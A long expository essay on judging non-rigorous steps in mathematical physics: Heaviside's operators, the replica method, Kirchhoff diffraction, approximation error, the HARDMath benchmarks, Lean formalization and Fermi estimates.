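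Dirac restricted the use of the delta function from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor* (2004), he had two reasons for not worrying about it. It would cause no inconsistency as long as people used it only under an integral sign and never asked for its value at a point, and they could always replace it with a well-defined expression, though this would make the argument more cumbersome. Dirac's textbook also says that anyone who divides both sides of an equation by x must add an unknown multiple of δ(x) to one side. Dividing xδ = 0 by x then gives δ = cδ, which is harmless because c can be 1. A labeller who knew these rules could therefore have marked the integrals correct and the unrestricted division by x wrong, years before Schwartz explained why the rules worked.

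### Heaviside's operators

The British electrical engineer Oliver Heaviside had much looser rules. In the 1880s and 1890s he solved the differential equations of electric circuits by writing p for "the rate of change of" and then treating p as if it were a number. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, works through one of his examples. At time zero someone connects a constant voltage V to a coil with resistance R and inductance L. The current I obeys

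RI + L dI/dt = V.

Heaviside wrote this as (R + Lp)I = V, divided by R + Lp, and expanded the result in powers of 1/p:

I = (V/R) [(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …].

If p means differentiation, 1/p ought to mean integration from time zero. Integrating the number 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and n times gives tⁿ/n!. With these substitutions the series adds up to

I = (V/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L)),

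and putting this back into the original equation confirms that it is right.

A labeller with a mathematics degree might have marked Heaviside's division by p as a wrong step. McCullough-Benner argues that the method worked because Heaviside restricted it in several ways, most importantly by applying it almost exclusively to circuits in which nothing happens until someone closes the switch. Integrating a rate of change recovers the original quantity only up to its starting value, so differentiation (p) and integration (1/p) cancel only if that value is zero. If a current of one ampere were already flowing through the coil, the formula would still give a starting current of zero.

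Another restriction dealt with a contradiction. The voltage jumps at time zero and is constant afterwards, so its rate of change is zero at every later moment. Integrating zero gives 0, but if p and 1/p cancel, the result should be 1. Heaviside noticed this and chose 1, in effect treating the rate of change of a step as a delta function, decades before Dirac. He used such expressions only in the algebraic stage of the calculation and eliminated them when he translated the result back into a function of time.

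Heaviside made up other restrictions as he went along. He often changed the order of his operators, admitted that this was not always valid, and told readers that "Reservations should be learnt by experience." He thought it useless to state formally when his most powerful theorem applied. When the square root of p appeared in the equations for long telegraph cables, he calculated the same current in two ways and concluded that √p, applied to a step, must be 1/√(πt). He described this as one way in a thousand and gave no proof that the others would agree. The Royal Society, which had not previously sent his papers to referees, began refereeing them and eventually refused to publish his work on the subject.

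Most philosophers who write about applied mathematics say that it describes a structure which the physical system shares. This view has trouble accounting for Heaviside's practice, because his rules are inconsistent and no ordinary mathematical structure satisfies inconsistent rules. McCullough-Benner instead takes a mathematical representation to have three ingredients: a physical interpretation of the symbols, an initial description of the system, and a list of the inferences one may draw. We can then represent Heaviside's practice by leaving the troublesome inferences off the list. Whether a step such as "cancel p against 1/p" is allowed therefore depends on the circuit. It is allowed if the circuit starts with no current, but not if current is already running.

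One might object that such a list is only hindsight. If Heaviside dropped an inference after it had failed, he couldn't have used the list to avoid that failure. McCullough-Benner answers that Heaviside treated results from doubtful steps as fallible and kept comparing them with known results and with his understanding of the circuit. This is a good defence of Heaviside, who had plenty to compare them with, but it would not cover a solver who borrowed his methods and skipped the comparisons.

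### Half a replica

The replica method is a harder case, because physicists obtained the right answer from steps that nobody could justify even decades later. It comes from the study of spin glasses, materials such as gold containing a few per cent of iron. The iron atoms act as tiny magnets, or spins. Some pairs tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, more or less at random. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which every spin interacts with every other.

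To find the model's energy and entropy, one needs the average of log Z over all the random interactions, where Z is the partition function. Averaging a logarithm is difficult. Averaging Zⁿ is much easier when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ is the partition function of n identical copies, or replicas, of the system. So physicists use the formula

log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

The formula is sound. For Z = 10 and n = 0.001 the right-hand side is 2.305, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303. But physicists calculate the average of Zⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then let n shrink to zero in the result. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes this as cheating. The values of a function at whole numbers don't determine its behaviour near zero. For example, adding sin(πn) to Zⁿ changes nothing at any whole number, but it changes the limit by π. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand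 and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, points to an even more delicate step, in which physicists swap the order of two limits, n going to zero and the number of spins going to infinity.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick also assumed that every pair of replicas is equally similar. This seemed safe because the replicas are interchangeable. But their solution gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, about −0.16 at absolute zero, which they themselves pointed out is impossible.

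According to *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013), some physicists blamed the error on the non-rigorous parts of the replica method. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless then traced it to the seemingly harmless assumption about similarity. The correct solution has to minimize a certain function. The symmetric solution, which relies on that assumption, does so when n is above some value between 0 and 1, but not when n is below it, and the calculation needs n to go to zero. A labeller who looked for the least rigorous step would probably have passed the assumption and marked the "cheating" instead. The two are connected, because the assumption fails only because the calculation carries it to small n. Mathematicians later proved that the same assumption gives the correct answer at high enough temperatures.

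Giorgio Parisi's repair looked worse than the original. Others had tried dividing the n replicas into groups of m, with the similarity of two replicas depending on their groups. Parisi let m be a fraction. If m is ½, there are 2n groups, each containing half a replica. Parisi calls the idea crazy, but its predictions for the energy and specific heat agreed with simulations, and the entropy at absolute zero rose to −0.01. The paper's referee decided that the approach made no sense but that the numbers were reasonable enough to publish, and wanted Parisi to delete a closing remark that proposed dividing the groups repeatedly. By then Parisi had carried out the division infinitely many times and found that the entropy at absolute zero was exactly zero.

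Two mathematical arguments eventually confirmed the resulting formula. Francesco Guerra built a gradual path from the spin-glass model to a simpler system that can be solved exactly. He showed that the free energy can change in only one direction along the path, which proves that the true value lies on one side of Parisi's. Michel Talagrand proved the bound on the other side in a 2006 paper, and *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025) says this proof played an important role in his Abel Prize. Neither argument uses a fractional number of replicas. When Parisi wrote up the lecture, nobody had turned the original replica steps into a proof.

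### Light through a hole

Gustav Kirchhoff's 1882 theory of diffraction is accurate even though its assumptions contradict one another. The theory describes how light spreads after passing through a hole in an opaque screen. A theorem gives the light at any point behind the screen if one knows the wave's value and its rate of change perpendicular to the screen, at every point in the hole and on the screen's far side. Kirchhoff guessed both quantities. In the hole, he used the values they would have if there were no screen. On the far side of the screen, he set both to zero.

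Kirchhoff's second guess implies that no light comes through the hole. If the shape of a wave on a string obeys u″ = −k²u, and its height and slope are both zero at some point, the wave must be flat everywhere. Similarly, if a light wave and its rate of change perpendicular to the screen both vanish on any patch of the screen, the wave vanishes everywhere behind the screen.

Physicists don't draw that inference. They put the guesses into the theorem and use the resulting formula. For green light and a round hole a tenth of a millimetre across, the formula predicts a bright disc with its first dark ring about 0.38° from the centre, which agrees with experiment. The formula works well if the hole is many wavelengths wide and the observer is far away, but it can fail close to the screen.

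In *Miraculous Success?* (2011), the philosophers Juha Saatsi and Peter Vickers argue that Kirchhoff's theory is not even approximately true, so truth can't explain its success. Dropping either of the two guesses about the screen removes the contradiction, but the resulting theory is not always more accurate than Kirchhoff's. In 1966 Marchand and Wolf published a consistent derivation of Kirchhoff's own formula.

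If a labeller had to mark one step here as wrong, it would be hard to defend any choice except using the two guesses together. Yet a student who uses the formula for a distant screen has good evidence that it works there. The student may not use it for the light right beside the metal, or treat the assumptions as facts about the light in the hole.

### Licences that belong to a field

Each of these licences depends on knowing something about the subject. Stephen Toulmin proposed a general account of such arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). One of his examples is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject." The warrant for this step is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The warrant needs backing, here the nationality laws of the time, and it has exceptions, such as when both parents were foreigners. Toulmin held that arguments in every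 field have this layout but differ in their kind of backing, which may be a statute in law or an experiment in physics.

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), John Norton argues that there are no universal rules of induction, and that facts about the subject license each inference. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all samples do. If some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, an inference of the same form is not justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures, whereas samples of an element such as bismuth generally share their physical properties.

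Norton was writing about induction, but his idea fits Heaviside's calculation well. p and 1/p can cancel because no current flows before the switch closes. Stating this fact makes the step deductively valid, and a labeller could ask the solver to state it.

Other licences for inference are broader and riskier. In *Can mathematicians solve problems in physics?* (2020), a physicist recalls teasing mathematics students about the ergodic theorem, which is roughly the claim that a system's average behaviour over a long enough time matches the average over all its possible states. The physicist told them that mathematicians try to prove this, while physicists know it must be true. In Toulmin's terms, the backing is a long record of successful predictions about gases and other ordinary matter.

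Spin glasses are an exception to the ergodic assumption. Parisi describes how a cold spin glass can remain in one of many equilibrium states. Its response to a weak magnetic field then depends on whether the experimenter switches the field on before or after cooling. A solver who applied the ergodic assumption to spin glasses, as with gases, would predict a single value for this response, but experiments find two.

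So a labeller who relies on field-specific licences needs to know the field and its exceptions. Norton's account also leads to a regress, because the fact about chemical elements rests on earlier inductions, which needed facts of their own. Norton accepts this and denies that the chain has to end in a universal rule. In practice a labeller can stop at whatever the field accepts, but will then repeat the field's mistakes. One such mistake was the assumption that interchangeable replicas would be equally similar, which seemed natural to physicists in 1975.

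### The case for rigour

*Anything that starts with an integral sign* (2021) quotes a mathematician's 1963 complaint about optimists who assume that any symbol beginning with an integral sign has all the properties they would like. The mathematician was even more annoyed that these optimists often got the right answer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John von Neumann regarded Dirac's delta function as a mathematical fiction. He built a rigorous version of quantum mechanics without it, in papers that began to appear in 1927. Physicists could therefore choose between a convenient argument and a rigorous one quite early.

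Rigour would also make labelling much easier. Landsman (2025), in *Rigour from rules*, describes a rigorous proof as one in which each step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule, so that anyone trained in the rules can check it. The checker wouldn't need to know any physics. Landsman admits that hardly anyone writes proofs this way, and quotes the logician Jeremy Avigad on a drawback of formal derivations, which is that a single error invalidates them, while an informal proof can contain small mistakes and still give us good reason to believe its conclusion.

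The best-known argument over rigour between mathematicians and physicists began in 1993, when Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published an essay in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. They were reacting to a wave of new mathematics inspired by theoretical physics, much of it without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn valued the speculation but worried that later researchers could not tell which results were reliable, and that once someone had claimed full credit for a result, others had little reason to spend years proving it. They proposed that authors say openly when a result is conjectural, and that part of the credit be reserved for whoever proves it.

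The replies appeared the following year. Michael Atiyah objected that mathematics had often advanced through ideas that were dubious when new, and that too much insistence on rigour would have held them back. William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to improve human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Saunders Mac Lane defended proof as the basis of mathematics. The disagreement continues. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that even in mathematics, formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

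Physicists can also appeal to experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two textbooks on quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. Rudolf Haag's is mathematically precise but contains no techniques for calculating what experimenters measure, such as how particles scatter. Steven Weinberg's is less rigorous but has those techniques. A labeller who demanded full rigour would have to reject steps behind some of the most accurate predictions in science. Rigour can also introduce errors. McCullough-Benner quotes Harold Jeffreys, who harshly criticised Heaviside's mathematics but found that his method often took one page instead of five and left fewer chances for human error.

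Jaffe and Quinn's worry seems most pressing when no experiment, simulation or independent calculation can catch a mistake. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution was recognizably wrong because it gave a negative entropy, which is impossible in their model. If it had given a small positive value, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### What should a labeller have marked at the time?

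In 1975, someone labelling errors in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's derivation could have known that it contained a wrong step, because its conclusion was impossible at low temperatures, but could not have known which step it was. The earliest-error rule requires the labeller to pick a step, and the most suspicious-looking one would have been a bad guess. An honest labeller would have marked the whole derivation, or at least the several steps under suspicion.

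Parisi's fractional groups raise a different problem, because nobody had a justification for them, yet their results agreed with simulations. Marking them "correct" or "incorrect" would have ignored one of these facts. The referee's verdict, that the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable, was closer to the truth. Jaffe and Quinn later asked for essentially this, an explicit mark for results that are supported but unproved. But the referee also advised deleting the remark about further divisions, which was the best idea in the paper.

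McCullough-Benner separates the question of why it was reasonable for Heaviside to reason as he did from the question of why his results were correct. The philosopher Mark Wilson thinks Heaviside was lucky to hit on rules that later mathematicians could vindicate. McCullough-Benner disagrees and credits Heaviside's care in fitting his methods to each problem. Either way, Heaviside can't have taken a step because of a proof he had never seen. If the label on a step records whether the solver was entitled to take it, a later proof should not change that label.

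If the label records whether the step is valid, it depends on whether the later proof covers that step. Thomas Bromwich and others showed how to obtain Heaviside's results rigorously using what is now called the Laplace transform. The symbols don't correspond exactly, but the modern calculation for the coil follows much the same course as Heaviside's and gives his division by R + Lp a clear meaning, so a labeller can now mark that division as valid. Guerra and Talagrand proved Parisi's final formula by a different route, so their work supports the formula but doesn't justify the half-replicas in his derivation. A rollout label could not reflect this difference, because both Heaviside's and Parisi's derivations reach the accepted answer.

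A later proof can also make the standard for an inference stricter. Bromwich liked Heaviside's method and found it quicker than his own, but recommended using it only for results that one could also derive rigorously. McCullough-Benner considers Heaviside's looser policy reasonable before the rigorous method existed, and Bromwich's policy better afterwards. An engineer could therefore be careless to leave a step unchecked thirty years after Heaviside acceptably did so in 1899.

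## How can one tell whether an approximation is good enough?

Checking an approximation starts with measuring its absolute or relative error. The absolute error is the size of the difference between the approximate value and the true one. The relative error is that difference divided by the size of the true value. An absolute error of one metre is a relative error of 1% for a hundred-metre field and 50% for a two-metre door.

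People usually approximate because they don't know the true value, so they can't calculate either error. Mathematicians instead ask how the error behaves as some quantity, usually called ε, shrinks to zero. Two expressions f and g are asymptotically equal, written f ~ g, if f/g approaches 1. Order notation is weaker, since f = O(ε) means only that |f| is at most some constant times ε once ε is small enough. The constant could be 0.001 or a million, so "the error is O(ε)" puts no limit on the error at ε = 0.01.

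### Dominant balance

The equation 0.01x² + x − 1 = 0 is easy to solve exactly, so it is a good test of dominant balance, a method applied mathematicians use on equations they can't solve exactly. The solver guesses that two of the terms nearly cancel and the rest hardly matter, then drops the rest and solves what remains. Putting the answer back into the dropped terms shows whether they are small.

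| Term dropped | Answer | Size of each kept term | Size of dropped term | True root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01x² | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| −1 | −100 | 100 | 1 | −100.990 |
| x | ±10 | 1 | 10 | none nearby |

The answers 1 and −100 are both within 1% of a true root. The answers ±10 fail the check, because the dropped term is ten times as large as the terms kept. (Dropping the −1 also allows x = 0, but then the kept terms are both zero and the dropped one isn't.)

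Still, dropping the middle term isn't wrong in itself. In 100x² + x − 1 = 0, dropping it gives x = ±0.1. At those values the x term is a tenth the size of the others, and both answers are within about 5% of the true roots. So a labeller can't judge the line "neglect the x term" without the numbers.

The root near −100 also shows that relative error can shrink while absolute error grows. With ε in place of 0.01, the approximate root is −1/ε and the true one is close to −1/ε − 1. As ε shrinks, the relative error goes to zero, so the approximate and true values are asymptotically equal, but the absolute error rises towards 1. The approximation is good enough for someone who needs the root to within 1%, but not to the nearest tenth.

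Putting the answer back in only tests the roots that the solver has found. A solver who argues that 0.01x² is tiny and stops at x ≈ 1 has taken a sound step and lost a root, which only a count of the roots would reveal. The check can also pass a bad answer. Consider the pair of equations

0.01x + y = 0.1,
x + 101y = 11.

If the solver drops 0.01x, the top equation gives y = 0.1, and the bottom one then gives x = 0.9. The dropped term is 0.009, less than a tenth of the terms kept, so the answer passes the check that the dropped term is small. But the true solution is x = −90, y = 1. The error is large because the equations describe two nearly parallel lines, and a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

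### Solving a nearby problem

An approximate answer is usually the exact answer to a slightly different problem. *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods* (Corless and Fillion, 2016) proposes judging the answer by how far that problem is from the original.

Corless and Fillion give the example x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. They put ε in front of the x, expand the root in powers of ε, and get x ≈ 1 + ε/5 − ε²/25. The original equation has ε = 1, which is not small, and the formula then gives 1.16. Substituting 1.16 into the left-hand side gives −0.0597 instead of zero, a leftover that numerical analysts call the residual. So 1.16 is an exact root of x⁵ − x − 0.9403 = 0, whose constant is about 6% smaller than the original. If the original constant were known only to within 5%, Corless and Fillion would be inclined to accept 1.16, even though 6% is just outside that range.

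This test doesn't depend on how the solver got the answer. The residual shows that setting ε = 1 in a series meant for small ε did little harm, even though a labeller who went by the rules might mark it as a mistake. The test also catches slips. In another example, Corless and Fillion found a residual that shrank in proportion to ε, not ε² as it should have, and traced this to having typed 183 instead of 138.

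A small residual does not guarantee a small error. In the pair of equations above, x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 are the exact solution if 0.109 replaces 0.1 on the right-hand side. If the 0.1 is exact, the correct answer is x = −90, and 0.9 is badly wrong. If someone measured the 0.1 to within 10%, x could be anything from −191 to 11, and −90 has no better support than 0.9.

To turn a residual into an error bound, one has to know how sensitive the equation is to changes in x. The slope of x⁵ − x − 1 is 5x⁴ − 1, which is at least 8.05 for every x above 1.16. The function therefore rises from −0.0597 at x = 1.16 to zero within 0.0597/8.05, or about 0.0074. So the true root lies between 1.16 and 1.1675, and the estimate of 1.16 is at most 0.64% too low.

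### A good step that ruins the next line

Suppose θ is 0.1 radians, a little under 6°, and a solver replaces cos θ with 1. The true value is 0.9950, so the error is 0.5%, and most labellers would let it pass. If the next line needs 1 − cos θ, however, the true value is 0.0050 and the solver gets zero, an error of 100%. The absolute error is the same in both lines, but after the subtraction it is being compared with a much smaller true value.

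Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the calculation that uses it. Suppose a pendulum on a string of length L is at an angle θ of 0.1 radians from vertical, and a solver approximates cos θ as 1. The error in cos θ is only 0.5%, but the bob's height above its lowest point is L(1 − cos θ), so the solver would conclude that the bob never rises. Keeping one more term, cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2, gives 1 − cos θ to within 0.1%. If the next line had needed 2 + cos θ instead, approximating cos θ as 1 would have been fine, with an error of 0.17%.

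The earliest-error rule requires a labeller to mark one line as the first error, and the choice here isn't obvious, because the replacement is accurate where it is made and the subtraction is correct arithmetic. The subtraction seems the better choice, since there the solver relies on more accuracy than the approximation has. But a labeller who checks each line separately, without comparing the size of the result with the size of the earlier error, would mark both as correct.

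Writing down the error would remove the difficulty. At θ = 0.1, cos θ lies between 0.995 and 1, so 1 − cos θ lies between 0 and 0.005. Both statements are true, and anyone can see that the second range is too wide to calculate a height from.

### Controlled approximations

Physicists call an approximation controlled if they have a bound on its error that shrinks as some parameter does. Without such a bound, the approximation is uncontrolled, though it may still be very accurate, as Parisi's half-replicas were.

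Yang (2026), in *Bridging Scales*, reviews a method that breaks down and a controlled one that replaced it. Both follow a quantum particle whose wave oscillates on a tiny scale ε. The older method, named WKB after three physicists, treats the wave as a single ripple whose height changes slowly, and carries it along the paths a classical particle would take. Where two paths cross, the calculated height becomes infinite. Yang notes that any force that focuses particles produces such crossings.

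The newer method, the Frozen Gaussian Approximation, builds the wave from many bell-shaped packets of fixed width. Mathematicians have proved that its error is at most Cε, where C depends on the forces and on how long the particle travels, but not on ε. In one test with ε = 1/128, the result looked identical to a high-accuracy reference solution.

Yet with the same ε, the method fails when a fast particle meets a steep barrier. Under relativistic quantum mechanics, about 48.5% of the wave passes through, but in the approximation almost all of it bounces back. The error bound holds only if the forces meet certain conditions, so a labeller who sees "ε is small" has to check those conditions too.

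Sometimes a solver can predict where an approximation will stop working. *Tube Integrability in a Time-Dependent Nonlinear Oscillator* (2025) derives an approximate solution for an oscillator and estimates how long it stays accurate. For one starting value, the estimated limit was time 1,920, and the approximation agreed with a numerical solution up to time 500, where the comparison ended. In another case they differed by nearly 50% at time 500, but agreement was good within the predicted limits.

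A bound of the form Cε still leaves the size of C open. Number theorists have begun to replace such constants with actual numbers, and Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, gives examples. If one adds up the logarithms of all the primes up to x, the total is asymptotically equal to x. Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky proved that for every x ≥ 2 the relative error is at most

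121.0961 (log x/R)^(3/2) e^(−2√(log x/R)), where R = 5.5666305.

This bound has no hidden constants, but at x = 1,000,000 it allows an error of about 2,000%, while the actual error is 0.15%. It does not guarantee an error below 1% until x exceeds roughly 10¹⁴⁶. A labeller who accepted only proved bounds, and had only this one, would have to reject a very accurate approximation. Number theorists avoid this problem by calculating the smaller cases directly. In another theorem that Tao describes, explicit estimates cover every n from 89,693² (about eight billion) upwards, and computer calculations cover the smaller values.

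### A benchmark made of approximations

*HARDMATH* (Fan, Martinson and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,466 problems whose answers are approximate formulas, based on a Harvard graduate course in asymptotic methods. A program picks random coefficients, works through the steps of a standard method such as dominant balance, and adds explanatory text to each step. It then compares the formula with a numerical solution at chosen points. Fan and colleagues kept a problem only if the relative error was below 10%. They considered it impractical to check every solution step by step, but people inspected plots for the 366 problems in the main test set.

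Many of the problems ask for an integral of 1/(ε + P(x)), where P is a polynomial. The recommended method treats the area under the curve as a rectangle. For

I(ε) = ∫ dx/(ε + 2x⁶), from zero to infinity,

the curve is highest at x = 0, where its height is 1/ε. For the width, the solver takes the point where the curve has fallen to half that height. This happens when 2x⁶ = ε, so the width is (ε/2)^(1/6). Multiplying the two gives

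I(ε) ≈ 0.891/ε^(5/6).

The exact integral is π/3 ≈ 1.047 times the estimate, so the estimate is 4.5% too low for every ε. It has the right power of ε but is not asymptotically equal to the integral. The half-height rule is a convention that happens to work well for this curve.

It works less well for others. If the polynomial is a single power xⁿ, the estimate is too low by these amounts:

| Power n | Estimate too low by |
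|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 9.97% |
| 6 | 4.5% |
| 13 | 1.0% |

Fan and colleagues chose a single 10% threshold to filter all their problems. That filter would barely pass the fourth power and would reject the third, though the solver reasons the same way in both.

The printed sample solution also contains a wrong formula. The polynomial is 2x⁶ + 2x⁹ + 5x¹¹ + 5x¹³. For small ε, the solution correctly uses the sixth-power term. For larger ε, it switches to the thirteenth-power term and gives the width as a thirteenth root, which should lead to 0.884/ε^0.923. The next line instead gives 0.7647/ε^0.8333. Since 0.7647 is the sixth root of 1/5, where 5 is the coefficient of x¹³, the solution has carried over the exponent from the small-ε case. Calculating the integral numerically shows how far off each formula is.

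| ε | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% too low | 15% too high |
| 10 | 15% too high | 8% too high |
| 100 | 37% too high | 5% too high |

With a 10% threshold, a test at ε = 1 alone would pass the wrong formula and reject the right one, while a test at ε = 100 would do the opposite. The error may be in the program or only in the printed sample. Either way, a person reading line by line could catch it without calculating anything, because a thirteenth root can't turn into a sixth root.

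In another sample, the task is to find a formula that is accurate as x goes to infinity. The printed answer contains the factor e^(0.37x), where the unrounded exponent is 0.3655x. Rounding to two figures changes the exponent by only 1.2%. As with the cosine, this step looks harmless but causes a problem in what follows, here when the exponential is taken. At x = 100 the answer is 57% too large, and the error keeps growing with x, so the formula gets worse in the limit it is meant for.

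Fan and colleagues also had a language model grade intermediate steps, with partial credit. One problem was to find the roots of εx⁸ + x⁴ − 1. The model being tested gave the four roots of size 1 for small ε but missed the four large ones, so it got half marks for that part. Partial credit seems a fair way to label a sound but incomplete approximation.

The follow-up, *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 211 problems, most of them harder. Students in the Harvard course wrote or adapted the problems, attached a numerical check to each solution, and reviewed one another's work. To grade a model's answer, a program gives every variable a random value between 1 and 2 and compares the model's formula with the students'.

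That procedure would not work on an open-ended question. For small ε, 1 − ε and 1/(1 + ε) are equally good first-order approximations, and at ε = 0.01 they differ by about 0.01%. At ε = 1.5 they give −0.5 and 0.4. The students ran into a version of this problem early on, when they asked for an expansion without specifying how many terms to keep. They had to rewrite such questions so that only one formula would count as correct. This makes the grader consistent, but it only checks whether two formulas match. The evidence that the students' formula is accurate comes from their separate numerical checks.

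The scores on both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, the best model on HARDMath, OpenAI's o1-mini, got 62.3%, and GPT-4 got 43.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking led HARDMath2 in May 2025 with 60.1%. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, got 61.0% on HARDMath problems with no special guidance.

### What a computer can certify

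Comparing a formula with numerical values is the most common check, but it covers only the values someone tries, and the numerical calculation can also go wrong. *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026) compares several ways of calculating the same integral. They agree when a parameter N is small, but at N = 20 one of them fails completely because of numerical instability, so a mathematically correct formula can still fail a numerical check.

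Interval arithmetic makes numerical checks rigorous. The computer stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and, after each operation, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value stays between them. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) uses it to show that a continuous function is negative at 0.00302016597701562048 and positive at 0.00302016597701562050. The function must be zero somewhere between these two points, which locates the zero to about seventeen significant figures.

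An ordinary decimal has no guaranteed error bound, however many digits it has. *A power-saving asymptotic for a Möbius-weighted GCD quadratic form* (2026) contains a theorem, checked in Lean, that a certain sum T(N) differs from a constant times N by at most some multiple of N^(2/3 + δ), for any δ above zero. The theorem covers every N from 8 upwards, but because the multiple is unspecified, it gives no numerical bound for any particular N. The paper also gives T(N)/N as about 0.3311236 at N = 1,000,000, and a separate calculation puts the constant at about 0.3311220. Neither decimal has a rigorous error bound, and the proof uses neither.

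Fan and colleagues' 2024 statement that approximate solutions like theirs "cannot be formalized" in tools like Lean now looks too strong. "The rectangle estimate is between 4% and 5% below the integral" is an ordinary inequality, and a proof assistant can check a proof of it. "I(ε) ≈ 0.891/ε^(5/6)" can't be formalized as written, because without a stated error it isn't a definite claim.

The search for an answer can be as rough as one likes if the final check is exact. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) used programs that searched with ordinary rounded arithmetic and wrote their results as exact fractions. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, then confirmed the inequalities in just under five hours. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) starts from an approximate solution and proves bounds on its error by finite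 calculations, much as we used the slope to bound the error for the fifth-degree equation above.

These projects differ in what the reader has to trust. One calculation in the radii polynomial framework runs as compiled code, so its result also depends on Lean's compiler. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) uses Lean for the logic and a separate interval library for the numbers. *DSLean* (2026) instead translates the output of an interval solver into a full Lean proof, so the reader doesn't have to trust the solver. The Lean proof of the theorem Tao describes assumes that an estimate from 2018 is correct.

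Arguments about orders of magnitude are harder to formalize than single inequalities. *O-Forge* (2025) uses a language model to propose how to split the range of the variables, and a computer algebra system can then often prove the inequality on each piece. Yang considers a lemma from the Frozen Gaussian derivation that replaces a distance with a factor of ε. Stating it in Lean's style requires five explicit conditions, several of which a hand derivation would leave out. Proving it would require a theory of oscillating integrals that Lean's main library does not yet contain.

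Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, see the explicit conditions as a benefit of formalization. They suggest that physicists state the order of each approximation, the inequalities that define where it holds, and the assumed error bound. Physicists seldom write these down, and formalization would force them to. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports that formalization exposed an error readers had missed in the main theorem of a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper. That paper had been chosen because it was expected to be easy to formalize and free of errors.

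Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. As Krippendorf and colleagues point out, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system. *AxQM* (2026) found published benchmark problems that included a crucial step among their assumptions, so the proof never had to establish it. *FormalScience* (2026) describes a Lean proof that replaced a quantum state, which is a vector, with a single complex number.

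It is easy to introduce a contradiction when formalizing an approximation. Suppose a solver formalizes the small-angle step by assuming that sin θ = θ for every θ. Since sin π = 0, this implies π = 0, and from that contradiction Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. A sound version would assume, say, that |θ| ≤ 0.1 and carry the bound |sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6 through the rest of the derivation. Lean could then confirm that the final answer is within 1% of the true value, though the tolerance would still have to come from the question.

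## When is a rough estimate or a rule of thumb a mistake?

An asymptotic formula gets more accurate as some quantity shrinks, so a solver who doubts it can find out where it works. But a biologist who guesses that fish in the ocean swim about 20 metres apart has no theorem for working out how far off the guess is. Scientists make such guesses anyway, often to check a longer calculation or to decide whether one is worth doing.

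A Fermi estimate breaks an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiplies them. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of the first atomic bomb test at 10 kilotons of TNT from how far the blast carried some scraps of paper. The accepted figure is now about 21 kilotons.

### Counting the fish in the sea

In *Fermi Questions*, a guide to the estimation event at the Science Olympiad (an American school competition), Abrams estimates the number of fish in the oceans in three steps.

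1. The Earth is a sphere about 12,800 km across, so its surface area is π × 12,800², or about 5 × 10⁸ km². Oceans cover 70% of it, which is 3.5 × 10⁸ km².
2. Suppose most fish live in the top 10 metres. The volume they live in is then 3.5 × 10¹⁵ m³.
3. Suppose neighbouring fish are 20 metres apart, so that each has about 10³ m³ to itself. Dividing gives about 3 × 10¹² fish, or three trillion.

The film *Finding Nemo* gives 3.7 trillion. Abrams calls the match "somewhat accidental", because slightly different guesses would have led to a different answer.

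Fish 20 metres apart have 20³ = 8,000 m³ each, not 1,000, so the third step should have given 0.44 trillion. The guessed depth of 10 metres is also far too shallow, since plenty of fish live throughout the sunlit top 200 metres and below. With a depth of 200 metres and 8,000 m³ per fish, the answer is about 9 trillion. The shallow depth made the original answer 20 times too low and the volume mistake made it 8 times too high, so the two errors mostly cancelled by accident.

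A labeller could object to both lines. They can find the slip with the cube without knowing anything about fish, but they need some knowledge of the sea to spot that 10 metres is too shallow. The spacing of 20 metres is the hardest to judge, because almost no one knows the right number.

### How errors in the factors combine

When a solver multiplies guesses, their errors multiply too, so the logarithms of the errors add:

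log(estimate/truth) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ,

where εᵢ is the logarithm of the i-th guess divided by its true value. Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and each have standard deviation σ. The variances then add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. With six factors that are each typically off by a factor of 2, the estimate is typically off by 2^√6, or about 5.5. The worst case, in which all six guesses err in the same direction, is 2⁶ = 64.

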